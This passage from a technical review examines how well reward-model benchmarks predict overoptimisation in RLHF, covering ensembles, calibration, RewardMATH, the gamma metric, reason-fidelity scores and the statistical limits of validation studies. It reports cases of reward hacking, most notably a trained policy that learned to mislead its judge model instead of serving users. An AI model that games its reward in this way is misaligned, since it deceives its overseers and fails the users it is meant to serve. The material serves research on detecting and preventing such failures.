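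Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was strong. It was strongest on prompts that test safety or whether a response answers the question, and weakest on mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety and relevance are more a matter of degree, whereas a small slip in mathematics makes the whole answer wrong.

Some of the correlation between accuracy and calibration may be automatic. If several reward models average about 90% confidence and are overconfident at every confidence level, one with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.20 and one with 80% accuracy has an ECE of 0.10. In that case, calibration adds no information beyond accuracy. It would be most informative where the two metrics rank models differently, but Thies and colleagues left calibration's effect on trained policies to later work.

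### Uncertainty about the score itself

A confidence derived from one reward model's scores doesn't distinguish between two equally good responses, for which 50% is correct, and responses the model can't compare reliably because it was trained on too little similar data. Estimating the uncertainty of each score can separate these cases. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods that each produce a score r and an uncertainty u for every response.

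- A set of 20 small output networks sits on top of one fixed language model, and u is the standard deviation of their scores.
- Eight versions of the language model differ in small sets of added weights, known as LoRA adapters, and u is again the standard deviation.
- A single fine-tuned policy provides implicit scores, based on how much more likely each response has become. Switching off random parts of it 20 times gives 20 scores to compare.
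- A Bayesian output layer estimates how precisely the training data determine its weights, and derives u from that.

The interval r ± cu, where c sets its width, gives the plausible range for each score. *RewardUQ* counts a ranking as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. If one response scores 2.0 ± 0.4 and the other 1.0 ± 0.5, the intervals run from 1.6 to 2.4 and from 0.5 to 1.5, so the ranking is confident. The gap between the scores could range from 0.1 to 1.9, so the probability that the first response is better lies between 52% and 87%.

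A useful method should be confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. *RewardUQ* combines the two in a ranking score:

score = C_right / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − C_wrong / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

A is accuracy, C_right is the share of all pairs that the reward model ranks confidently and correctly, and C_wrong is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. With an accuracy of 80%, C_right of 48% and C_wrong of 5%, the score is 0.57 − 0.14 = 0.43. The weight of 0.2 is a compromise between rewarding confidence and rewarding accuracy, and a different weight could change the order of the methods.

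The study trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, so the test prompts and the sources of the responses both differed from those in training. The expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.1. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small output networks on one of the three datasets.

The starting model had more effect than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model fixed improved considerably when they started from a Skywork reward model instead of a general-purpose Qwen model. These methods can't measure uncertainty about the fixed part. If the language model represents a good answer and a bad one identically, every output network receives the same input for both.

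*RewardUQ* excludes reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of training settings. As a result, it doesn't show whether a higher ranking score leads to a better policy.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensembles are the most common way to estimate uncertainty. This approach assumes that reward models trained on the same data will give similar scores where the data determine the answer and different scores elsewhere. Disagreement is then a sign that a score may be wrong, and measuring it doesn't require labeling the response.

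Using an ensemble's lowest score or standard deviation first requires its members to share a zero point, which training on comparisons alone doesn't give them. If one member's scores were all about 10 points below the others', the lowest score would always come from that member, and the standard deviation would mostly reflect that arbitrary offset. *RewardUQ* and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) both address this by adding a penalty to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero.

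Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. The table applies these to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Gold score | Five proxy scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
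| Fools one member | 2 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 2.0, 9.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 | −0.53 |
| Fools all members | 0 | 6.0, 5.8, 6.1, 5.9, 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.99 |

Averaging ranks the response that one member overrates above the good response. The other two rules avoid this mistake, but all three give the top rank to the response that every member overrates.

In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, all three rules improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, which doesn't require measuring disagreement. Measuring disagreement did help when labels were noisy, because gold reward fell as n grew under the plain average but not under the two cautious rules.

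Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance much more.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Coste and colleagues' experiment could detect only some kinds of shared error. If their gold model overrated long answers, the ensemble would learn that bias from the gold model's labels, and the experiment would count it as correct.

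Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human preference data on summaries and on conversations with an assistant. A further task concerned the factual accuracy of summaries. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

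The reward models differed much more once the team optimised against them. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time, for both summaries and conversations. Under best-of-n, reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the winners much lower scores than the selecting model did. Models that shared its pretraining seed scored the winners higher than those with other seeds, which suggests they shared some of its errors.

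During reinforcement learning, the team also sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, and it fell most with a weak KL penalty. This method directly measures the shift that optimisation causes and requires no gold labels.

Agreement between reward models can also fall because a policy's responses become more alike in quality, even if the models' errors don't grow. If each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, the correlation between two reward models is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With a noise variance of 0.25, the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.5 when more similar responses reduce the gold variance from 1 to 0.25.

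Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles made policies more robust than single reward models did, and that ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked best. But none eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for overall summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the members of an ensemble had learned to reward the same habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked less well than the other rules they tried for combining scores.

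Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with variance 1. A single member's error has variance 2. Averaging k members leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by k, so the total variance is 1.2 with five members and 1.01 with a hundred. The spread among the members reflects only the individual part, so a developer can't use it to detect the shared error, which the policy can still exploit.

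Different pretraining seeds help by making some shared errors specific to individual members, but pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including multiple output layers on a shared network, ensembles of LoRA adapters, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. One comparison it cites found LoRA adapters more effective against reward hacking than separate linear output layers. However, members that start from the same pretrained model inherit the same blind spots, an objection Eisenstein and colleagues make to both LoRA ensembles and weight averaging. Weight averaging also leaves only one score for each response, so the developer can no longer use disagreement between members as a sign of error.

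### Evidence on overoptimisation

Disagreement between ensemble members has the best evidence of any of these measures, because Coste and colleagues varied how it affected the reward and measured the effect on gold reward. With noisy labels, penalising disagreement prevented a fall in gold reward that plain averaging did not. The members must therefore have disagreed on many of the overrated responses that best-of-n was selecting.

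Disagreement is a doubtful basis for choosing between reward models, because an ensemble with less disagreement before training may not lead to less overoptimisation. In Eisenstein and colleagues' results, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds disagreed more and worked better. Less disagreement can mean that the members share more errors.

The one favourable result for rewritten benchmarks comes from Wu and colleagues' pair of reward models. They compared finished policies at a fixed selection strength of n = 64, where the more robust reward model chose better responses. They didn't track gold reward as selection became stronger, so the result doesn't show that the more robust model's gold reward would peak later.

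Disagreement among reward models may be more useful for monitoring training than as a score computed beforehand. A team can measure it on the current policy's responses at every checkpoint, without labels, and send the responses with the most disagreement to human judges. The judges would also need to label some responses on which the reward models agree, because disagreement would not have flagged the overlong summaries and formulaic answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

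## Test sets and scores designed to predict overoptimisation

Most benchmark designers choose their comparisons first and then check whether the scores predict anything about the optimised policy. A few teams have instead started from the policy's results and looked for the comparisons and scoring methods that would have predicted them.

### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

The mathematics part of RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by a version of GPT-4 that had no RLHF training. One problem asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution reaches the answer, 900, in two lines. GPT-4 takes eight numbered steps, drops a factor of 2 and gets 225. A reward model that simply scored shorter solutions higher would rank this pair correctly.

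*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark built to remove this shortcut. GPT-4 rewrites each correct human solution to read like a language model's, and various language models supply nine wrong solutions to the same problem. As in RewardBench 2, the reward model must score the correct solution above all the wrong ones, so random scoring succeeds 10% of the time. The paper also reports mean reciprocal rank, which is less strict.

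A test with one wrong solution per problem checks a reward model on only one mistake, but best-of-n sampling exposes it to many and selects a wrong solution if even one scores highest. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it ranks a correct solution above nine wrong ones only 39% (0.9⁹) of the time. Wen and colleagues also found that including more responses to each prompt made a test more informative.

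*AceMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics problems but around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. General language models acting as judges did even worse. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most of those outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade and a tie counts as a failure.

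A harder test doesn't necessarily predict the results of optimised policies better. Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with those results and that RewardBench scores show almost no correlation. About seven months later, the same group published the figures needed to check this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025). They scored 14 reward models with both layouts and used them to optimise MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy specialised in mathematics. Five of the reward models are process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of the whole. The table shows six examples, and its last two columns give the percentage of problems in MATH500, a standard set of 500, that the optimised policy solved.

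| Reward model | RewardBench layout | RewardMATH layout | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9% | 55.1% | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 37.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8% | 20.3% | 37.0% | – |
| OpenAssistant Pythia-1.4B | 95.1% | 7.0% | 26.2% | 26.0% |

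Across all 14 reward models, scores on the RewardBench layout explain 3% of the variation in best-of-64 results, and scores on the RewardMATH layout explain 94%. These are r² values (squared Pearson correlations) calculated from the published scores. For the ten reward models with PPO results, the figures are less than 1% for the RewardBench layout and 67% for the RewardMATH layout.

The older layout, used in RewardBench, can be badly misleading. The OpenAssistant model ranked 95.1% of RewardBench's pairs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 20.2% when the team replaced the human solutions with GPT-4o's rewrites and left the wrong solutions unchanged. Most of its original score must therefore have come from telling human writing from machine writing. The layout underrated ReasonEval-7B, whose accuracy was far below chance even though it selected better solutions than the OpenAssistant model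 did.

The 94% is probably an overestimate. The 14 models range from a small general-purpose one to specialists in mathematics, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. The test and the best-of-64 experiment also use the same problems. Reassuringly, RewardMATH's layout still explains 83% of the variation on a separate set of 390 problems from China's college entrance examination.

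RewardMATH may partly measure skill at mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open language models that had no reward-model training and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on mathematics problems and their scores on RewardMATH. This makes it doubtful that a good RewardMATH score is much evidence of how well a model judges essays, though it doesn't make the benchmark a worse guide for someone training a mathematics policy.

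### The degree of overoptimisation

To compare test designs systematically, Kim and colleagues needed a single number for what happens when someone optimises against a reward model. They took best-of-n curves of the kind Gao and colleagues fitted and measured the area between two of them:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the fitted curve when the gold reward itself selects the responses, g is the curve when the reward model under test selects them, and k is the largest x in the experiment. (The paper gives k as the largest KL divergence, but x is the square root of the divergence.) The gold reward measures the quality of the selected responses in both cases. γ, which the paper calls the degree of overoptimisation, is 0 if the reward model selects as well as the gold reward and about 1 if its selections are no better than the reference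 policy's average.

In an invented example, let f(x) = x(1 − 0.1x) and k = 2.4. Selecting with reward model G gives g(x) = x(0.8 − 0.2x), and selecting with reward model H gives g(x) = x(0.5 − 0.0125x).

| | Area under the curve | γ | Peak within the range | Gold reward at x = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 2.42 | 0 | None, still rising | 1.82 |
| G | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.80 at x = 2.0 | 0.77 |
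| H | 1.38 | 0.43 | None, still rising | 1.13 |

Only G overoptimises in the usual sense, since its gold reward peaks and then falls. H selects weakly but keeps improving and ends with the better policy. Both have the same γ. Despite its name, γ is the average shortfall over the whole range of optimisation, not the peak, the proxy–gold gap or the final gold reward.

The team measured γ on MATH500 with n up to 1,024 (about 5.9 nats), once using the Skywork process reward model in the table above as the gold reward and once using the correctness of the final answer. Each reward model had to score more than 500,000 solutions, so they wanted a test that could predict γ with less computation.

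γ correlated closely with the results of both best-of-64 and PPO, with r² above 0.7 for PPO. The agreement with best-of-64 is partly automatic, because best-of-64 on MATH500 is one point on the curve that γ summarises. PPO is the more informative check, because its policy was trained on problems outside MATH500.

They repeated the work with a second policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two versions of γ, one measured against a reward model and the other against correct answers, should be separate measurements. But in the published results for this policy, one is 0.567 times the other for 12 of the 13 reward models where both are above zero. Separate measurements would be unlikely to give such a constant ratio, so one column may have been calculated from the other. It is safer to treat the two as one result for the Llama policy.

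### Which comparisons track it

Kim and colleagues tried 16 test designs on the same reward models. The designs differed in the source of the correct and wrong solutions, the number of each, and the method for turning scores into a result. The table gives r² between the test result and γ, with correct answers as the gold reward. "Varied" means the team drew solutions at random from a pool of different language models.

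| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Rule | MetaMATH policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human (RewardBench) | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | Pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 human | 1 varied | Pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | Pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 varied | Pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | Beats all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
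| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 3 varied | Beats all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite (RewardMATH) | 9 varied | Beats all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 styles from GPT-4o (RM-Bench) | 3 styles from GPT-4o | Average of 9 pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 3 varied | 3 varied | All beat all | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 varied | 3 varied | Average of 9 pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Matching the style of the correct and wrong solutions made the largest difference. With one varied wrong solution per problem, replacing the human solution with a rewrite raised r² from 0.25 to 0.82. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so length alone often revealed which solution was human-written.

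The source of the wrong solutions mattered almost as much. Three restyled versions of one wrong GPT-4o solution gave an r² of 0.21, while three wrong solutions from varied models gave 0.92 with the same number of comparisons. Even one wrong solution from the varied models did far better than the three restyled ones. This counts against RM-Bench's approach of restyling one response, at least for mathematics. To check whether length differences between styles explained the low r², the team compared only solutions in the same style, but r² fell further, from 0.41 to 0.34.

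Using one model to write all the wrong solutions is risky even when the correct ones are well matched. With GPT-4o's rewrites, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on which of four models wrote the wrong solutions. Drawing them at random from the whole pool gave 0.82, and a second random draw was within 0.001 of that value.

Most of the benefit of adding comparisons came from the first few. Going from one varied wrong solution to three added 0.10 for the MetaMATH policy and 0.14 for the Llama policy, while going from three to nine added only 0.02 and 0.06. Someone with a limited labelling budget could reasonably stop at three.

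A reward model might learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing in the rewrites, since GPT-4o wrote every correct solution and few of the wrong ones. Drawing correct and wrong solutions from the same pool reduces that risk. This approach did about as well, so recognition of GPT-4o probably didn't cause the high correlations.

The team also tried its approach outside mathematics, with three correct and three wrong responses per prompt, nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling from the Llama policy. For programming, the new test predicted the results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, its r² was not significant, and although its rank correlation was above 0.6, a value of 0.6 arises by chance nearly one time in ten with nine reward models. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results. A language model judged both the test responses and the final safety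 results, and the team attributes the instability to that model's judgments. The evidence for the design is good in mathematics, encouraging in programming and weak in safety.

### Why the closest match to γ was not the best predictor

The last two rows of the table use identical responses and differ only in the scoring rule. One rule gives credit for a problem only if all three correct solutions outscore all three wrong ones, while the other gives credit for each of the nine correct-wrong pairs separately. The two rules compare as follows for the MetaMATH policy.

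| Rule | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beat all | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Average of 9 pairs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The strict rule matches γ more closely but predicts PPO less well. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and recommend using γ to check a benchmark rather than designing one solely to maximise its correlation with γ.

The pattern also has a simpler explanation. The team calculates γ from best-of-n curves, and best-of-n depends on whether a wrong solution gets the highest score, which is close to what the strict rule tests. PPO, however, learns from every score. A reward model that places one wrong solution slightly too high fails the strict rule completely, but it may still give PPO a useful signal on the other eight pairs, which the average counts. On this view, γ describes one kind of optimisation and is not a general measure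 of overoptimisation that the benchmark has overfitted. A test that closely matches γ has the same limitation.

The difference comes from only ten reward models, whose PPO policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems. The standard error of one such percentage is about 2 points, so the whole range is only about twice the sampling error of a single result. The comparisons are somewhat more precise than that suggests, because every policy was tested on the same problems. With the Llama policy and nine reward models, the difference nearly disappears (0.79 against 0.82). The warning is sensible in principle, but these experiments don't establish that the averaging rule is better for PPO.

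### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

All these designs use only scores. A generative reward model also writes an explanation, and it can choose the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the first response but credits the bullet points, even though the response is better because it is sympathetic.

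The team calls this spurious correctness and defines a fidelity score that excludes it:

fidelity score = (right verdicts with sound reasons) / (all comparisons) = accuracy × (1 − spurious share)

The spurious share is the fraction of correct verdicts whose reasons fail the check. A reward model with 75% accuracy and a spurious share of 40% has a fidelity score of 45%.

To check the reward model's reasons, the team first has Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs with comments from several annotators, Gemini combines those comments. RewardBench 2 and the votes collected by Frick and colleagues come without comments, so Gemini receives the correct label and explains why that response is better. Gemini then picks out the decisive differences in the reference explanation, looks for them in the reward model's explanation, and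 passes or fails the reward model's explanation. For example, a vague remark that one response is "more detailed" fails if the decisive difference in the reference is a calculation error.

The policy's reward doesn't include the explanations. In the team's PPO experiments, the reward model compares each new response with a fixed one from another language model, and the policy receives +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The explanations still matter because they suggest how the verdict would change on other responses. A judge that really does prefer bulleted lists is right about the presentation example, but a policy could get a favourable verdict from it by adding bullet points to a cold answer. However, the written explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict, so a fidelity score is indirect evidence of how the judge will behave.

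The experiment that prompted this work compared two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Spurious share | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Fidelity score | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| Policy after PPO | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The policy, Qwen3-8B, earned steadily more reward from both reward models. Its scores on tests of mathematics, science, programming and conversation rose with one reward model and fell sharply with the other.

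### How much the fidelity correlations show

Lai and colleagues then correlated each score with the average performance of the trained policies. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last two are calculated from their published scores, excluding RRM-32B.

| Test set | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
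| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The paper doesn't state how many reward models were used to compute these correlations, but its results are consistent with seven. Six are closely related, consisting of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B without further training and two further-trained versions of each, and the seventh is RRM-32B. All seven were used to train the same policy. With seven models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.88 for a correlation of 0.366 and from 0.68 to 0.99 for one of 0.947, so the two intervals overlap.

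Much of the contrast comes from one model, RRM-32B, which has ordinary accuracy but led to a failed policy. Leaving it out raises the correlation for accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 0.37 to 0.81. Fidelity still does better on all three test sets, but by a much smaller margin. It is still useful to detect a reward model that ruins the policy, and RRM-32B could not have been identified as one from its accuracy.

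The team trained two of the remaining six judges to give correct verdicts with reasons that pass the check, using an open model as the checker, and these two produced the best policy at each size. This is good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence for the metric, since the training could have improved the judges in ways that the fidelity score doesn't measure. Results for the other judges are mixed. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% and lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the untrained judge.

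The score also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which writes the references and marks the explanations. When the team tested Gemini as a reward model, its spurious share was the lowest of all, between 1.6% and 5.6%. On the Chatbot Arena votes, Gemini was less accurate than Qwen3-14B (62.7% against 65.2%) but had a higher fidelity score (61.6% against 41.1%). Some of the fidelity gap may be due to Gemini giving higher marks to explanations that argue the way its own do. The team compared Gemini's marking with human judgment on 53 explanations, all by Qwen3-14B, and reports an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

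There can also be more than one good reason for the same verdict on a pair of responses, and a strict check would fail a good explanation that differs from the reference. Lai and colleagues accept this but point out that strong models from other developers rarely fail. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode had a spurious share of 3.4% on RewardBench 2. Its share was 11.7% on HelpSteer3, where the references come from human comments, so the objection may be stronger when people supply the reasons.

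*EnGRICH* uses a more graded score called Keypoint-F1. A model trained on human critiques lists the points that a good explanation should make about a pair of responses, and another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect, the score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. An explanation that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67, whereas a pass-or-fail check would have to accept or reject the whole explanation. *EnGRICH* uses the score as a reward when training generative reward models, and gives credit for reasons only when the verdict is right. Testing whether the score also predicts how well the optimised policy performs would need a comparison like the one in *R-Align*.

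### What each test changes

| Test | Responses | Comparisons per prompt | What counts as success | Random scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | Human solution and GPT-4 error | 1 | Correct solution scores higher | 50% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4 rewrite and errors from many models | 9 | Correct solution beats all nine | 10% |
| Three against three, strict | Both kinds from many models | 9 | All correct ones beat all wrong ones | 5% |
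| Three against three, average | Both kinds from many models | 9 | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 50% |
| Fidelity score | Pairs from existing benchmarks | 1 to 3 | Right verdict and sound reasons | At most 50% |

The designs from Kim and colleagues work for any reward model that can score a solution, but they need many responses known to be wrong. These are easy to collect in mathematics and programming, but for open-ended writing someone would have to judge each response. The fidelity score can use existing preference pairs on any subject, but it needs a written explanation, so it cannot assess the reward models that output only a number, which many developers still use.

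The two approaches also catch different faults. A judge might give sound reasons on familiar pairs and still overrate one wrong solution in ten, which would barely change a fidelity score based on single pairs. Another might rank the correct solution above all nine wrong ones because none of them has the feature it wrongly rewards. Checking its explanations could reveal this fault before policy training exploits the feature. A tester could combine the approaches by giving a generative reward model one good response and several varied bad ones, then marking its reasons for each verdict, though every added comparison would mean more reasons to check.

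## How far the validation studies can be trusted

Most validation studies correlate a metric with the gold reward of policies optimised against several reward models. The gold reward is usually itself a model, and any weakness in it affects the result.

### Gold rewards that share the proxy's errors

Wen and colleagues used reward models as the gold reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 reward models on four policies, did the same. If the gold reward and the proxy make the same mistake, this design counts the mistake as quality.

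Suppose the true quality of responses has variance 1. The gold reward equals true quality plus a bias of variance 1, such as higher scores for confident prose, plus noise of variance 0.25. Reward model X has the same bias and its own noise of variance 0.25. Reward model Y has no bias but has noise of variance 1. If these components are all independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows.

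| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy by gold reward | 85% | 66% |
| Gain in gold reward from best-of-16 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| Ranking accuracy by true quality | 73% | 75% |
| Gain in true quality from best-of-16 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

A study using this gold reward would find that X is the better reward model and that accuracy correctly predicted this, but Y actually leads to slightly better responses. Nothing within the study would reveal the error, because the same gold reward supplies both the test labels and the final grades.

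*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case of this. The researchers used scores from a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, then trained policies against those judges with reinforcement learning. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

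| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy according to gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 89.3 | Strong |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 85.9 | Strong |

Agreement on fixed examples did not predict which policies the gold judge would rate highly. The more serious problem was that a Llama policy trained with the 4B judge had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. The researchers found this by inspecting over 100 of the policy's responses, and rewriting the judge's instructions several times did not fix it. The policy also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred its answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

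Without the manual check, the study would have concluded that judges with copied reasoning are safe to optimise against. These judges may have failed because they copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. The check covered only one policy, and the two Qwen policies did worse on the public benchmark, so the failure may not be typical.

Adding a second judge gives limited extra assurance because judges can share the same errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The models matched human labels between 70% and 74% of the time, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. If each is right on 72% of summaries, both must be wrong on about 22%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be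 mistakes in the labels, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Shang and colleagues repeated their experiment with another gold reward model and with a GPT judge and saw similar trends. This guards against errors specific to one gold model, but not against errors that all three share.

Researchers usually compare a judge's choices with those of human raters on ordinary responses, before any optimisation. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the judge and the human raters preferred the same response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The researchers had written one response in each pair to ignore what the user wanted. They did not report a similar check on the outputs of the trained policies, where a judge is most likely to fail.

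Researchers usually defend synthetic gold rewards by arguing that human labels cost too much. This is a good argument for a full curve of gold reward against optimisation, since grading 14 reward models at ten checkpoints on 1,000 prompts would take 140,000 judgments. It is weaker for the final policies, because people can grade a random sample and use it to correct the judge. Suppose a judge gives a policy a win rate of 70% on 2,000 responses, and people grading a random 200 of them record a win rate 15 points lower than the judge's on the same 200. The corrected estimate is 55%, with a standard error of roughly 3 or 4 points.

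Human judgment also has limits. Gehrmann cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Using checkable answers avoids this problem, but not every task has them.

### What a handful of reward models can show

However many prompts a study uses, the sample size for its correlation is the number of reward models. The usual approximate confidence interval starts by converting the correlation r to

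z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n reward models. Suppose that a study finds a correlation of 0.4 across 13 reward models, the number that Shang and colleagues compared. Then z is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.32, so the 95% interval for z is −0.20 to 1.04. Converting back gives a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.8.

| Reward models | 95% interval if r = 0.4 | 95% interval if r = 0.7 |
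|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.61 to 0.91 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 9 | −0.36 to 0.84 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 13 | −0.19 to 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

A study would need about 47 reward models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.4 from zero. This figure is approximate for rank correlations and assumes that the reward models are independent. Reward models from the same family probably share strengths and weaknesses, so ten related models may provide little more information than three or four unrelated ones. The same applies to Lai and colleagues' seven or so judges, most of which are related, and to the ten reward models from which Wen and colleagues formed ninety pairs.

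Trying many metrics on the same small sample makes chance findings more likely. If a team tested 16 unrelated and useless metrics on 13 reward models, the best would typically show a correlation of about 0.5. Real metrics overlap, which reduces this effect. The effect could not produce the r² of 0.94 that Kim and colleagues found in mathematics, but it could easily produce a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two metrics.

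*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model prefers the answer that meets a particular user's criteria. Its validation used only six reward models, which is too few to establish much. The researchers optimised a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters against these reward models, and a larger Qwen model judged the results. In the table, accuracy is the average over the benchmark's three subject areas.

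| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank under best-of-16 | Rank under PPO | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 5 | 4 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 5 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 6 | 6 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 2 | 2 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a reward model's two ranks and n is the number of reward models. For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, which gives 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For PPO, they add up to 22, which gives 0.37. Both match the published values. With six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither result is significant. Random rankings would give 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, and 0.26 or more about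 a third of the time.

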